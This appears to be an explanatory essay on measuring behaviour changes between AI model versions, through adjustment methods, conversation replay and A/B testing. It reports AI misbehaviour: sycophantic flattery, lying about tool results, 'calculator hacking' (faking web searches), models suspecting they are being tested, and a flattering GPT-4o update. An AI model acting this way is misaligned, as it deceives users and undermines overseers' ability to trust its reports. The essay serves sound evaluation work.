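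The choice of mix can determine whether flattery appears to rise or fall. Suppose the new version flattered in 9% of the other conversations instead of 7%. On the old mix, its rate would be 10.1%, which is 0.4 points higher than the old version's. On the new mix, its rate would be 11.75%, which is 0.5 points lower than the old version's on that mix. A developer should always state the target mix, and preferably publish the rate for each type of request so that readers can apply their own mix. It should also use the same mix for a whole series of releases, because otherwise the changes from one version to the next won't add up to the change from the first to the last.

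Standardisation assumes that the two versions' conversations are comparable within each type. They won't be if "advice" conversations are mostly about careers for one version and mostly about relationships for the other. Narrower types help, but each contains fewer conversations. With 20 languages, 50 tasks and 50 topics there are 50,000 combinations, so even 100,000 conversations per version would leave an average of two in each, and a rate based on two conversations can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

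### Regression

Regression avoids this problem by fitting one equation to all the conversations. The simplest version for the example is

flattery = a + b · (new version) + c · (advice)

where flattery is 1 if the judge found any and 0 otherwise, and each term in brackets is 1 or 0 in the same way. The number b is the estimated difference between the versions. Adding 20 languages to the equation takes 19 more numbers, not a separate rate for every combination of language and task, so regression can handle many more characteristics than standardisation can.

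However, the developer has to assume that the new version changes flattery by the same amount in every kind of conversation. In the example, the change is −5 points in advice and −1 elsewhere. Fitting the equation to 10,000 conversations per month gives b = −1.6 points, which matches neither answer in the table. Ordinary regression gives the most weight to types of request that both versions received often, so b is the average change for a mix with 15% advice, which neither month had. The developer can fix this by adding a term for the new version's extra effect on advice, then using the equation to predict both versions' flattery rates on a stated mix of requests. This recovers the table's answers of −1.4 and −2.0.

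An equation also gives predictions where there are no data. If the old version never received a question about spirituality in Tamil, the equation will still produce a prediction by adding its estimate for Tamil to its estimate for spirituality, and the records contain nothing to check that prediction against.

Adding controls can move an estimate in either direction. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic used regression to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. Among conversations about the same narrow task, the gap shrank to about 3 points, but further controls for model, use case and country raised it to about 4. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but acknowledges that those who signed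 up early may be different from those who signed up later.

### Matching on the text of the request

Matching keeps more of what the user wrote than a label such as "advice", which discards most of it. For each message sent to the new version, the developer finds a similar message sent to the old one and compares the two replies. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, describes exact matching on text as nearly impossible. The developer therefore has to define similarity by choosing a way to turn text into numbers, a measure of distance and a rule for pairing messages.

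How to match requests depends on the purpose of the comparison. In one application, *Matching with Text Data* (2018) pairs newspaper articles about the same events, but two messages about the same subject may still call for different replies. In a study of flattery, "Is my poem any good?" and "Be brutal, is my poem any good?" would make a poor pair because only the second user asks for harsh criticism.

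In a study of refusals by Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, Kireyev paired refused requests with similar ones that the model had fulfilled. Each pair needed a text similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 is identical) and almost equal risk scores. The model had refused 537 of 2,207 risky requests, but this rule produced only 61 pairs. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.90, the refused request was for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the fulfilled one was for something harmful to say when destroying somebody's house. These requests share a template but differ a good deal in content. A stricter rule would exclude such pairs, but the result would describe only the few requests that many people send in nearly the same words.

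Kireyev could also rely on the model's own randomness, but comparisons of versions usually lack this advantage. When users choose their version instead of getting one at random, two people who send the same words may still differ in other ways.

### Weighting by the probability of using a version

The last method keeps all the conversations but counts some more than others. The developer first estimates each conversation's propensity score, e, the probability that a request of that kind went to the new version. To compare both versions on the new version's mix of requests, the developer then weights each of the old version's conversations by e/(1 − e) and leaves the new version's unweighted.

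In the example, 1,000 requests for advice went to the old version and 2,500 to the new one, so e is 2,500/3,500, or 71%, and each old advice conversation gets a weight of 2.5. For all other requests, the counts are 9,000 and 7,500, so e is 45% and the weight is 0.83. The old version flattered in 250 advice conversations and 720 others. After weighting, these count as 625 and 600, for a total of 1,225, or 12.25% of 10,000, the same result as standardisation.

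Propensity scores are useful when requests differ in dozens of characteristics. In 1983 the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed that comparing cases with the same score is enough to balance all the characteristics used to calculate it. The developer can therefore match requests on one number instead of sorting them into 50,000 types.

But a propensity score can't be right if the records lack something important. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) explains that matching on a propensity score estimated from text is in general biased when the text only partly reveals how people really differ. For example, lonely people might prefer the warmer of two versions, but a lonely person's request for a soup recipe may show no sign of loneliness.

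Weighting can also make a large sample behave like a small one. If the new version received 99 of every 100 requests of some kind, each old conversation of that kind gets a weight of 99, and a single odd reply can distort the result. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the old version's 10,000 conversations give an estimate only as precise after weighting as 8,000 unweighted conversations would. If a few weights are very large, that equivalent number can fall to a few dozen.

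Kireyev combines weighting with a model of users' responses, which gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct. He also tried three other methods, and matching on text typically came within 1.2 points of his main estimates. Matching on the risk score alone was typically 4.4 points away, so the score was probably too crude by itself. As he points out, agreement between the methods can't rule out hidden differences between users, because those differences would bias all four.

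### Three Claude models on the same axes

In its July 2026 study of values, Anthropic compared three models, sampled equally in 20 languages, after controlling for task, topic and the values users expressed. The table shows each model's average position, in standard deviations from the mean.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference against caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
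| Warmth against rigor | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigor | about 0.07 towards rigor |
| Depth against brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

The figure for Opus 4.7's rigor follows from the other two, since the three samples are the same size and their deviations from the common mean should add up to zero. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

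Anthropic also describes the behaviour behind these positions. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked, and offered comfort without judgement. Opus 4.6 got straight to the point and stayed within the scope of the request. Opus 4.7 warned of risks unprompted, pushed back on false assumptions, and criticised users' work candidly.

The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 matters most here because they are successive versions of the same product. On the first axis they are 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33 standard deviations apart. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Differences among the three models account for only about 3% of the variation on this axis.

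A small average shift can still matter to users. On the same assumptions, if 5% of Opus 4.6's conversations are cautious enough to annoy people, about 9% of Opus 4.7's would be. Regular users would also notice the change more easily than someone comparing a single conversation with each model. Someone who had 20 similar and independent conversations with each model would have about an 85% chance of finding Opus 4.7 more cautious on average.

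### Whose conversations the positions describe

Equal sampling gave each of the 20 languages 5% of the conversations, so English counted no more than the least used language. This is one possible target mix, but it doesn't reflect how often people use each language. Suppose the shift towards caution between the two Opus models were only 0.10 in English and averaged 0.34 in the other languages. The equally weighted shift would still be 0.33. But if half of all real conversations were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other languages, the average shift across real conversations would be 0.22.

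Anthropic has enough data to calculate the shift for any mix of these languages. With roughly 5,000 conversations per model in each language, the standard error of the difference between two models in one language is about 0.02. Weighting the differences for the 20 languages by each language's share of traffic would give the shift users actually encountered.

Users' choice of model is harder to adjust for. According to the Economic Index's March edition, people on paid accounts used Opus for 55% of computing tasks but 45% of educational ones. Controlling for task accounts for that difference. But Sonnet was the default, so people who used Opus had presumably switched to it, and people who switch may differ from those who don't in ways that aren't visible in their messages.

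This problem affects the comparison between the two Opus models less, because both attract people who want Anthropic's most capable class of model. It still has some effect, since people who kept using Opus 4.6 when 4.7 was available may have preferred the older model's shorter answers.

### Controls that the model can change

Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values often match, complement or oppose the user's, which is a good reason to control for users' values. But users may state some of those values in response to the model.

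Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job and open a café. Opus 4.7 warns her that she could lose her savings, and she replies that she does want to be careful with money. Sonnet 4.6 might have praised the idea, and she would then have talked about her menu. If the judge reads the whole conversation, it records financial prudence as her value only in the first case. Adjusting for that value then treats part of the model's effect as a difference between users.

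An invented example shows how much this can remove. A thousand people send the same opening request to each of two versions. The old version warns 20% of them about risk and the new one warns 40%, so the true difference is 20 points. Afterwards, half of the people warned express prudence, and a tenth of the rest do.

| | Old version | New version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, among users who expressed prudence | 100 of 180 (55.6%) | 200 of 260 (76.9%) | 21.4 |
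| Warned, among all other users | 100 of 820 (12.2%) | 200 of 740 (27.0%) | 14.8 |

Of the 2,000 users, 22% expressed prudence. Standardising to that share gives a difference of about 16 points, so the adjustment removes a fifth of a real effect.

Controlling for a user's reaction can also make two versions look different when they aren't. Suppose that nearly everyone mentions their savings after talking to Opus 4.7, but only anxious people do with Sonnet 4.6. Comparing users who mentioned their savings would then mean comparing mostly ordinary people with anxious ones. If all models are gentler with anxious people, Sonnet will look warmer even if both models would treat the same person alike. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives a medical parallel. A treatment that saves lives can leave more weak patients among its survivors, so comparing survivors is misleading.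 Assigning versions to users at random wouldn't solve this. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) notes that the same problem arises in randomised trials.

Dropping users' values as a control is also a problem, because it would discard real differences in what people wanted from the start. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), which deals with before-and-after comparisons between groups, argues that including such a variable and leaving it out are both hard to justify.

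The best solution is to label the user's values, task and topic from the first message only, before the model has replied. The developer can still measure the model's values over the whole conversation. Task and topic are included because the model's replies can change them too. For example, Opus 4.7 tends to suggest next steps, and a user who takes up a suggestion may turn a request for feedback into a planning task.

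Even first messages aren't fully independent of the model, because people adapt to it over many conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, compared how varied 246 users' messages were as the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and reports that a new model may prompt users to experiment again. A developer could therefore repeat the analysis using only each user's first conversation with a version, before that version's replies can change the user's habits.

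Adjusting for some characteristics that precede the reply can also add bias, according to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024). It recommends adjusting only for those that influence the treatment (here, the choice of version), the outcome (the behaviour) or both.

### Do users' impressions confirm the results?

The impressions Anthropic cites in support of its profiles include Claude.ai users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Staff described Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as brief.

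The match is weak evidence about the adjustment, because these users formed their impressions from ordinary conversations, without any adjustment. They would have had the same impression if Opus 4.7 hedged more partly because people brought it riskier questions. Some of them had presumably tried several models on their own questions, though, which holds the user constant, unlike Anthropic's sample.

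The match is also looser than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 is known for rigor and leans furthest in that direction, but its own figures seem to put Opus 4.6 slightly further, at 0.10 against about 0.07. A general sense of agreement would easily hide a discrepancy this small. In a stricter test, people would compare pairs of replies to the same message without knowing which model wrote which, and Anthropic would check whether their ratings matched both the size and direction of each difference.

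### Overlap between the versions' users

All four methods need overlap, meaning that both versions must have received every kind of request being compared. Sometimes that is impossible. If only the new version can open videos, nobody can tell from the records how the old one would have discussed them. If a model is available only to subscribers, free users of another model have no counterparts among its users. And if a developer moves everyone to a new version on the same day, no date has conversations from both, so no adjustment can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date.

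Kireyev had this problem with Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model that refused 68% of risky requests. He estimated the chance of refusal at over 90% for nearly half of the requests, and the model had answered so few similar ones that he left it out of his main results. He also required an effective sample of at least 100 refused conversations for each model he included.

A developer comparing versions can plot the propensity scores for both and look for ranges where one version is almost absent. A common rule is to drop conversations with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. This makes the estimate more reliable but changes the target mix. If the rule removes most conversations about videos, for example, the result no longer applies to people who upload them. The developer should therefore report which kinds of request it dropped. Equal sampling ensured that Anthropic's three models overlapped in language,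 but it did not ensure overlap in task or topic.

### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

No method can adjust for what the records don't contain, but a developer can calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, some users have an unrecorded trait, and the error it causes is

(share of the new version's users with the trait − share of the old version's) × effect of the trait on the behaviour

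Suppose that being an expert makes a user's conversations half a standard deviation more cautious, which would be a large effect compared with the differences between models. To explain the whole shift of 0.33 between the two Opus models, experts would have to be 66 percentage points more common among Opus 4.7's users, even after the controls. Hidden differences between users are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift. They could quite plausibly explain the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which is only 0.05 on the same axis and would require a difference of just 10 points in the share of experts.

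Rosenbaum developed a similar calculation for matched pairs. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 pairs of similar requests in which exactly one of the two replies was flattering, and the flattering reply came from the old version in 600 of them. If the versions were equally flattering and the users alike, the developer would expect about 500. Rosenbaum's measure, Γ, is how many times higher one person's odds of having used the old version could be than their match's because of some hidden trait. In the worst case, where the trait also predicts flattery almost perfectly, a Γ of about 1.3 would make the result statistically insignificant, so the finding is fragile despite the large number of pairs. Kireyev treats results as suggestive at best if a Γ below 1.5 could overturn them, and as strong if it would take a Γ of 3 or more. Six of his 13 main results were strong by this standard.

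Recorded differences can help developers judge whether a hidden difference of a given size is plausible. If controlling for task, topic and language hardly changes the estimated difference, an unrecorded trait would have to matter more than all of these to overturn it. If those controls remove most of the estimated difference, as they did in Kireyev's analysis of Koala-13B, another trait could easily remove the rest. Developers should therefore publish the unadjusted difference next to the adjusted one.

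A developer can also compare the same people's conversations with both versions, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, such as expertise or a preference for blunt answers. This requires linking each user's conversations over time, which reduces their privacy. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, for instance, draws a new random sample for each study and doesn't support following users. The developer also still has to adjust for what each person asked, because someone with access to both models may take a tax question to Opus 4.7 and a broken friendship to Sonnet 4.6.

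## Replaying recorded conversations with the new version

Usage records contain only one version's reply to each message, so the developer uses replay to get the other version's reply. The developer takes a recorded conversation, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the other version write the next reply. The conversation up to and including that message is called the prefix.

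Suppose a woman asks the old version whether to text her ex-husband on his birthday, and it assures her that he will be touched. The developer removes this reply, gives her message to the new version, and has a judge label both replies for flattery. Because both versions answered the same message from the same person, nothing about her can explain a consistent difference between their replies, including facts missing from the records, such as how lonely she is. Statistical adjustment can't correct for those missing facts.

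Replay also needs fewer conversations. Detecting a fall in flattery from 9% to 8% takes about 12,200 conversations per version if each version answers different messages. If both versions answer the same messages, and 3% of them get flattery from both, about 8,600 messages are enough, because an unusual batch of messages affects both versions. The developer can also generate ten replies to each message instead of one, which averages out much of the randomness in the model's replies.

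Models don't seem to mistake replayed conversations for tests more often than they do real ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. A judge can still misread one version's style more often than the other's, so the developer needs human labels for both versions.

### Two versions and two sets of requests

With two versions and two sets of prefixes, there are four rates to measure. In the example from the last two sections, where requests for advice grew from 10% to 25% of conversations, the rates of flattery would be:

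| | Old version's prefixes | New version's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version replies | 9.7% | 12.25% |
| New version replies | 8.3% | 10.25% |

Replay measures the 8.3% and 12.25% directly. Standardisation gave the same figures, but calculating those two required assuming that the two versions' advice conversations were comparable.

Differences within a column come from behaviour, because both versions respond to the same requests, and differences within a row come from the mix of requests, because the version is the same. The new mix raises the old version's rate by 2.55 points and the new version's by 1.95. The recorded rate rose by 0.55 points, from 9.7% to 10.25%, because the new version's rate on the new prefixes is 2.0 points lower than the old version's, which offsets most of the 2.55-point increase from the mix.

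Before a release, the developer can fill in only the left-hand column, since the new version has no users yet. This is enough to show how the new version would treat existing users' requests. The developer can fill in the right-hand column only after the release, and only if it can still run the old version.

Rerunning the old version on prefixes from its own users' conversations puts both versions in the same environment, even though the records already contain the old version's replies. Those replies came from the full product, with its tools and serving software, and a replay may lack some of these. If the developer compared the new version's replayed replies with the old version's recorded ones, the effect of a missing tool could look like a change in behaviour. Rerunning the old version also provides a check, because its replayed rate should match its recorded rate.

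### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of replay called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers drew user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic and had GPT-5.4 write one reply to each, given the conversation before it. Long conversations counted for more because they contain more messages. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking labelled them for 20 known kinds. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. The researchers then used GPT-5 Thinking, with the same instructions, to label about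 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the rates with the forecasts.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or harassment, and the other nine mostly cover deceptive or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. None measures refusals, warmth or sycophancy. The closest is "emotional reliance", in which the model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. The study is therefore better evidence about the replay method than about the four behaviours, although OpenAI expects the method to work for any property of a model's replies.

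The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* correctly reports that they fixed these forecasts before seeing the usage data, but the forecasts in the main results came after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

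These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, recorded | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

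The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. Emotional reliance was forecast to fall slightly but became two and a half times as common.

### Did the forecasts work?

Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with difficult prompts that had caused trouble in earlier models and that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. Thirteen disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%).

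This comparison is encouraging, but it covers only 13 changes, 4 of them from GPT-5.4. In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but that figure pools three releases, two of which they analysed in retrospect. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties. No model produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so they gave no direction of change for extremism. Excluding extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

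Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the recorded rates, on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's recorded rates.

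A forecast of no change was hard to beat. Replay was more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's old rates for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was slightly worse on average by the study's main score, which measures how surprising the recorded counts would be if the forecast were right. The poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened the average more than the good forecast for lying about tools improved it. The forecasts registered before the release were also more accurate than the old rates for 11 of the 20 categories.

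Williams and colleagues point out that replay did much better where the rates had changed more. It was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly inevitable, since a no-change forecast is hard to beat when little changes. The pattern is also little help before a release, when the developer doesn't yet know which categories will change.

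The GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's recorded rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and five of these rates then moved in the predicted direction. A developer relying on the forecasts would also have expected harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking to become less common, but all three became more common.

Rerunning the old version would have prevented at least one of these mistakes. Replay put the harassment rate at 36.5 for GPT-5.4, about a third below the 56.0 recorded for GPT-5.2. But the paper also gives a replayed rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, apparently on that model's own prefixes, so the two models had almost the same rate under replay. The apparent fall came from comparing a replayed rate with a recorded one.

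The same thing happened with GPT-5.1, whose replayed harassment rate was about half its recorded rate (34.2 against 70.4). Replay still correctly predicted that harassment would fall with GPT-5.2, because the replayed rates were too low for both models. A biased environment, like a biased judge, can therefore still show the right direction of change if the bias is similar for both versions.

Replay can also uncover behaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it if OpenAI had run the audit before releasing that model. This result is useful, but it covers one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

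### Where the errors came from

To separate the sources of error, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to messages from its own users. If its replayed rate on those messages differs from its recorded rate, the replay environment must have caused the difference, since the model and the messages are the same. If its replayed rate on those messages differs from its replayed rate on messages from GPT-5.2's users, the prefixes must have caused the difference, since the model and the environment are the same. The bottom row of the two-by-two table shows this second comparison.

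The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they used different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

An error of a factor of 2.5 is large when the changes of interest start at a factor of 1.5. It could make an unchanged behaviour appear to have more than doubled, or conceal a real doubling. This was the worst case among 20 categories, so the error from prefixes was presumably smaller for most of them. But OpenAI puts the median error of its forecasts, from all sources, at a factor of 1.5, so about half of the forecasts were off by at least the smallest change that the paper counts as large.

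Whether the effect of the prefixes is an error depends on the question. To forecast next month's total rate of harassment, a developer needs next month's messages, and old ones are only a substitute. But a developer who wants to know whether the new version responds differently to the same messages can use old ones without this error, since both versions receive them. For that developer, the factor of 2.5 measures mix shift, and it means that one model's rate of misbehaviour can more than double between two sets of prefixes collected a few months apart.

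Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a longer period, but they suggest using the most recent conversations instead, because rates can drift a good deal within one model's deployment. Even recent conversations may be a poor guide if the new version has abilities that attract new kinds of request.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Anthropic also used replay in its study of personal guidance, published in April 2026. The study began with a random sample of 1 million Claude.ai conversations. Keeping one per user left about 639,000, of which 6% asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. Relationships also produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic focused its training on them. Typical failures included agreeing that an absent partner was in the wrong and helping a user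 read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was more often sycophantic when they did. The company identified typical forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving large amounts of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial conversations for training. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's published principles.

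Anthropic tested the resulting models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on real guidance conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Anthropic gave the new models part of each conversation, presenting the earlier replies as their own (a technique called prefilling), and graded what they wrote next. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and its rate was also lower across all kinds of guidance.

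In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 said the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Choosing conversations where an earlier model failed makes the test demanding, but it also introduces regression to the mean. A model's replies are partly random, so some of the chosen conversations contain a reply that was unusually bad for that model. Rerunning the same model on those conversations would often produce a better reply.

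Suppose the old version has a 10% chance of flattering the user in each of 500 conversations and a 40% chance in each of another 500. It will flatter in about 50 of the first group and 200 of the second. If the developer keeps these 250 conversations and runs the same version on them again, it will flatter in 10% of the 50 and 40% of the 200, or about 85 in total. That is 34%, even though the same version flattered in all 250 the first time.

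A new version that behaved identically would also score 34%, but comparing that score with the original replies would make it seem to have cut flattery by two-thirds. The right comparison is with a fresh run of the old version on the same prefixes. This is even more important because the judge will have flagged some of the chosen replies by mistake.

Anthropic seems to have made the right comparison. It measured Opus 4.7 against Opus 4.6, and its chart shows rates for models that continued the selected conversations, so this kind of luck should not explain the halving.

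The comparison can still be biased even when the developer reruns the old version. Conversations in which the old version flattered are mostly ones where it is prone to flattery, and the new version may be prone to it in different conversations. In the example, suppose the new version also has a 10% chance of flattery in half of the conversations and a 40% chance in the other half, but the halves are unrelated to the old version's. Both versions would flatter in 25% of conversations overall, but on the 250 selected conversations the new version would flatter 25% of the time and the old version 34%. If the chances were 0% and 50% for both versions, the rates on the selected conversations would be 25% for the new version and 50% for the old, and flattery would appear to have halved.

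This is an extreme case, because two successive Claude models probably share many weaknesses. Anthropic also describes the conversations as coming from "prior generations of models", and both of its detailed examples come from Sonnet 4.6. If Opus 4.6 wrote few of the original replies, the selection would be less unfair to it. Still, some of the measured improvement may come from how Anthropic chose the conversations. To find out how much, it could replay a random sample of guidance conversations with both models, and do the same with conversations in which Opus 4.7 was sycophantic.

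The result also doesn't mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic was testing whether a model could change course after sycophantic replies that it took to be its own, which is harder than answering well from the start. People who press a feedback button may also bring different problems from people who don't. (Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.)

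An earlier Anthropic post on protecting users' wellbeing shows how much the choice of conversations matters. It reports a similar test on a broad set of older conversations that weren't selected for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These percentages are low, but in simulated conversations all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than their predecessor, Opus 4.1. Some of the older replies may have needed no correction, which would make the low percentages less worrying.

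Anthropic attributes the differences partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer that relied only on the replay scores might rate Haiku the best of the three, even though many users would find it needlessly argumentative.

### Earlier replies by another model

A prefix usually includes the old version's replies. Suppose a novelist has sent five chapters, one at a time, and the old version has praised them all. In a replay, the new version is given this praise as its own earlier replies and asked to comment on chapter six. Even if it would have criticised chapter one, it may continue in the same tone to match them. Replay will then overstate how much the new version would flatter the same novelist in real use.

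This also complicates the two-by-two comparison. The old and new prefixes differ both in what users asked and in what each version had already told them, so the comparison across a row includes some of the versions' influence on the conversation as well as any change in users or tasks.

Opening messages avoid the problem because no model has replied yet. A developer can replay those separately and treat the result as its cleanest measure of a change in behaviour. But this leaves out conversations where users push back, which is when Claude was most often sycophantic. It is best to report results for opening and later messages separately. If the new version is much less flattering on opening messages but hardly different on later ones, the old version's replies may be making it behave more like the old version.

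### Missing reactions

Deployment Simulation generates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. If the new version tells the novelist that his dialogue is wooden, he might thank it or threaten to cancel his subscription. Whether the new version then stands by its criticism is an important part of how deferential it is. The recorded conversation can't be used to test this, because the novelist's next message was a response to praise.

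Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. However, their judge looked for misbehaviour in a single reply, and many of their categories, such as graphic violence, can occur without a long conversation. Their result is therefore weak evidence that single replies are enough to measure deference, which often shows only when the user objects.

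A developer could have another model play the user and continue the conversation. That would test whether the new version gives way, but the result would depend on how the simulated user argues. If the simulated novelist gives up after one polite objection but real novelists argue for ten messages, the test will make the new version look firmer than it is. The developer would first need to check that simulated users push back about as often and as forcefully as real ones when talking to the old version.

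### Missing tools and instructions

Many replies depend on what a tool returned at the time. A web search in April gives different results from the same search in March, and a model working on someone's files may have changed them. Letting an unreleased model repeat these tool calls on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues tested simulated tool responses on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the new model called a tool, a second model, the simulator, wrote the response that the tool would probably have given. The simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services. A third model tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator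 had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

In these sessions, GPT-5.4's replayed rates of misbehaviour were close to its recorded rates, which suggests that better tools can remove much of the error from the environment. Replay also indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI had the complete code for these sessions, but a developer will rarely have such a full record of what was on a customer's computer.

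Replays without simulated tools may also lack the tool errors that occur in real use. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it might be in a test in 0.018% of real conversations but 0.007% of replayed ones. A comment on the forum summary suggests that tool errors tend to prompt this reasoning, and that their absence explains the lower rate in replays. If so, replays could also miss other behaviour that appears when something goes wrong, such as pretending that a failed search succeeded.

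The developer also has to decide which system prompt, if any, to use in the replay. Anthropic ran its wellbeing tests on conversations about suicide and self-harm without one, to see the model's underlying tendencies. That is sensible for comparing two models, but users get the model together with its system prompt. If a new prompt tells the model not to flatter people, a replay without it will show more flattery than users receive. The developer can run each version with both the old and new prompts to find out how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

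Finally, the developer can't replay some conversations because it can't use them, such as those with file attachments in Williams and colleagues' study. A model may well flatter someone who uploads a whole novel and asks for an honest opinion, and a replay without such conversations wouldn't show whether the new version does this less.

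## Attributing a change to a release: rollouts, switchover dates and other moving parts

Replay can show that two versions answer the same message differently, but not how conversations then develop. To find out how a release changes real conversations, a developer has to give both versions to users and control who gets which.

### Random assignment

In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, and both groups use the product during the same weeks. The groups then differ only by chance in loneliness, expertise, language or any other trait, recorded or not. A school holiday or an advertising campaign affects both groups alike. If the judge finds flattery in 9% of the old group's conversations and 11% of the new group's, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, differences between users can't explain it. The judge may still have caused the gap by misreading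 the new version's style, which random assignment doesn't prevent.

The result includes everything that follows from getting the new version, such as any extra flattery after pushback that the version itself provoked.

Assigning users to a version is better than assigning single conversations. Someone who uses the two versions on alternate days may carry habits from one to the other, and a memory feature could carry over information from conversations with the old version to the new one. The developer should also count people in their original group if they change versions. If the users who most dislike flattery switched back to the old version, dropping them would leave the new group with people who invite flattery. Counting everyone as assigned keeps the comparison fair, though it understates the effect on those who stayed.

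An A/B test needn't be large. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 3,500 conversations per version are enough to detect a rise from 9% to 11%, assuming a perfect judge. But the test only measures what the developer designed it to measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had run an A/B test beforehand, and the results favoured the update.

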